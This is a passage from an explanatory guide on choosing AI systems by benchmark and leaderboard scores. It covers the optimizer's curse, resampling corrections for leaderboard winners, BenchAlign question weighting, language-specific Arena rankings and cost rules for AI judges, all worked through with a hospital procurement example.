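Even if no single score is biased, the winning score is too high on average, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They considered a choice between three options with evenly spaced true values. The table uses figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrected a simulation error that had made the problem look much smaller at moderate gaps. Gaps and overestimates are in standard deviations of the measurement error.

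| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, which is when the choice matters least. But it can still mislead a buyer who uses the winner's score to decide whether it is good enough. In the hospital's trial of five shortlisted systems, the winner would score about 82% on average, but its true success rate would average about 78.5%. A hospital that needs 80% would often adopt a system that falls short.

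Shrinkage corrects this on average, but it won't change which candidate comes first if all of them had equally long tests and the same expected score. The simplest check, which also needs the fewest assumptions, is to retest the winner on new tasks, because its luck on those is independent of the luck that helped it win. With 200 new tasks, the standard error is about three points. If the hospital's decision depends on a smaller difference, it needs more tasks.

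Public leaderboards have the same problem, and private ones would too, because it doesn't require cheating. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the problem by resampling. They drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the subset than on the full benchmark. They repeated this thousands of times, averaged the differences, and scaled the average down because the subsets had fewer tasks than the full benchmark.

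On SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, a score overstated by an estimated 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen of the 173 entries were too close together for the benchmark to separate reliably, so a buyer might as well choose among them by price or try several. The overstatement reached 3.9 points on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

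Xu and colleagues tested their method by picking winners on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winners' scores from 2.4 points to 0.7. They also calculate that halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. For a buyer, retesting one winner is much cheaper than quadrupling the trial for every candidate.

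### Learning which public scores deserve weight

So far we have assumed that the benchmark is valid. A buyer with trial results for enough systems could instead look for the benchmark questions that best predict those results. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* with a method called BenchAlign. It adjusts the weight of each question so that the weighted scores put as many pairs of models as possible in the preferred order.

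They had answers from more than 4,000 models to about 21,000 questions. To see whether the weights would work for new and larger models, they learned them from models below a certain size and tested them on models above it. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, with helpfulness as the target, the results were:

| Method | Pairs in the right order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All questions weighted equally | 54% | 0.15 |
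| Best-matching single task of 52 | 68% | 0.49 |
| BenchAlign | 78% | 0.71 |

This is a large improvement, but the preferences were simulated. Reward models scored each model's answers on a separate benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show that the weights would predict what people prefer. The method also needs questions related to the target. With another reward model, whose preferences had almost no correlation with the equally weighted score, BenchAlign reached a rank correlation of only 0.33.

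The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle for a buyer. Learning good weights took around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of about 20 models worked nearly as well, but Gutierrez and colleagues found those groups by trying many and couldn't identify them in advance. A hospital with trial results for ten systems has too little data to learn the weights or to search for a good small group.

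Picking the single best-matching task is simpler and gave more than half of BenchAlign's improvement in ordering pairs, but it is unreliable with only ten systems. Even if all 52 tasks were useless and unrelated to one another, the best of them would still correlate with the hospital's results at about 0.7 by luck. This is the optimizer's curse again, now in the choice of benchmark. The hospital should pick one or two tasks that resemble its work before it looks at the correlations.

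Patel and colleagues propose changing leaderboards to rank agents by what they call predictive validity. An agent would gain points for its average result and lose points if its rank varied between new kinds of test or its results varied between tasks. The new tests would use held-out tasks, other types of equipment, and reworded requests with irrelevant details added. There is some reason to want such tests, since in one study they cite, success fell from 84% on bearings to 43% on motors, and from 81% to 49% when requests were as vague as a real operator's might be.

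Nobody has tested whether the proposed ranking predicts performance in use. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, haven't set the weights in their formula, and list results that would refute their case, such as old and new rankings correlating at 0.85 or more on two of the three kinds of test. A trial would probably also expose problems in the formula. It penalises an agent whose rank rises on new tests as much as one whose rank falls. It also measures variation between tasks by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If tasks are marked pass or fail, an agent that passes 74% of them gets the full penalty and one that passes 76% gets none. A buyer can use the three kinds of test without the formula.

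### Different rankings for different users

A single ranking may also be a poor signal because users want different things. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. The overall ranking gave the eventual winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten. Rankings built from votes in one language or language family separated the models much more clearly. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last of the 52 among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

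One proposal is to replace the global list with a small portfolio of rankings. A program starts with the ranking that fits the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that fits the most remaining votes until nearly every vote fits at least one. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. A portfolio of six models chosen in a similar way covered twice as many votes as the overall top six.

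The 96% figure overstates how useful the five rankings are, because a vote counts as covered if any of them would have predicted it, and nobody has to say beforehand which one applies. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its reverse would together cover nearly every vote without helping a buyer choose. The language results are more useful because a buyer knows its users' language in advance. They are partly overfitted, since some rankings use as few as 50 votes and Moondra and colleagues judged each one on the votes used to build it. But random groups of votes didn't separate the models nearly as well, so the differences between languages are unlikely to be only noise.

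A hospital in Cairo should look at the Arabic ranking first. If that ranking is based on few votes, the hospital can shrink each model's Arabic score towards its overall score. An organisation with several kinds of user could try the top-ranked model for each, though it should check that running two or three systems is worth the extra maintenance.

### Deciding how much weight a score gets

A score works best as a minimum requirement when low scorers clearly can't do the job but score differences among the rest mean little, as with a licensing exam that every serious candidate passes. Before seeing the scores, the hospital should choose the lowest one it would accept, and then ignore how far each candidate exceeds it. Setting the minimum too high excludes good systems. With twenty candidates and r = 0.5, dropping the lower half of the benchmark ranking eliminates the best system about 15%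 of the time.

It makes sense to ignore a score if it was measured on a different version of the system or with tools the buyer won't have, if the candidates' scores differ by no more than the noise, or if there is good reason to think the validity r is negative. If r is −0.2, trialing the benchmark's top five would give a gain of about 0.67, compared with 0.93 from trialing a random five.

For AI judges there is a more exact rule. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, consider a trial in which an AI judge grades every answer and people regrade a random sample to correct the average. They prove that the judge is worth using only if

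judge's mean squared error < variance of human grades × human cost ÷ (human cost + judge cost)

Suppose a system succeeds at 75% of tasks, so that pass-or-fail grades have a variance of 0.1875, and a human grade costs 20 times as much as the judge's. The limit is then 0.179. A judge that disagrees with people on 10% of answers has a squared error of 0.10, well below the limit. By the formula, people should regrade about 24% of the answers, which gives the hospital the same precision for about 22% less money. If the judge disagrees on 18%, the hospital should pay people to grade everything, even though the judge agrees with them 82% of the time. The hospital can partly fix this by replacing each pass or fail from the judge with the share of such answers that people would pass. If people pass 88% of the answers the judge passes and 36% of those it fails, a pass counts as 0.88 and a fail as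 0.36. The squared error then falls from 0.18 to about 0.14, which is below the limit, so the judge is worth using again.

A shortlist should sometimes include a few low scorers. A buyer who tries only the top five can't discover whether the benchmark ranks systems backwards, and range restriction will make even a good benchmark look weak among those five. If the imagined hospital gives the fifth place in its trial to a system drawn at random from the sixteen below the top four, it gives up only about 0.03 standard deviations of expected gain, or less than 0.2 percentage points. One such system's result is weak evidence, since it would win the trial about 8% of the time even with r = 0.5. Hospitals that choose systems every year, or share results with one another, could collect enough of these cases to estimate r properly. A hospital making a single purchase needs a low scorer mainly if it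 has already seen one of the signs of a reversal.

Finally, further testing is worth paying for only if

extra gain × standard deviation of ability × number of tasks × value of one more success > cost of the extra testing

Suppose the hospital will send the system 10,000 requests, each extra success saves £5 of staff time, and grading an answer costs £2. Trying the benchmark's top five, instead of buying the top scorer, raises the success rate by about 2.9 percentage points, which is worth about £1,440 and costs £1,000. Also trying the other fifteen would add about half a percentage point, worth £240, for another £3,000, and would break even only at around 125,000 requests. These calculations leave out rare, serious errors, which can justify a longer trial of the finalist even when the average success rate doesn't.

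The hospital can also stop early if one system pulls far ahead. The method in *Which LLM to pick?* similarly uses fewer grades as the evidence for which model is best gets stronger. More grading is also unlikely to be worth its cost if two finalists are still level after several hundred tasks, because choosing the wrong one would probably do little harm.
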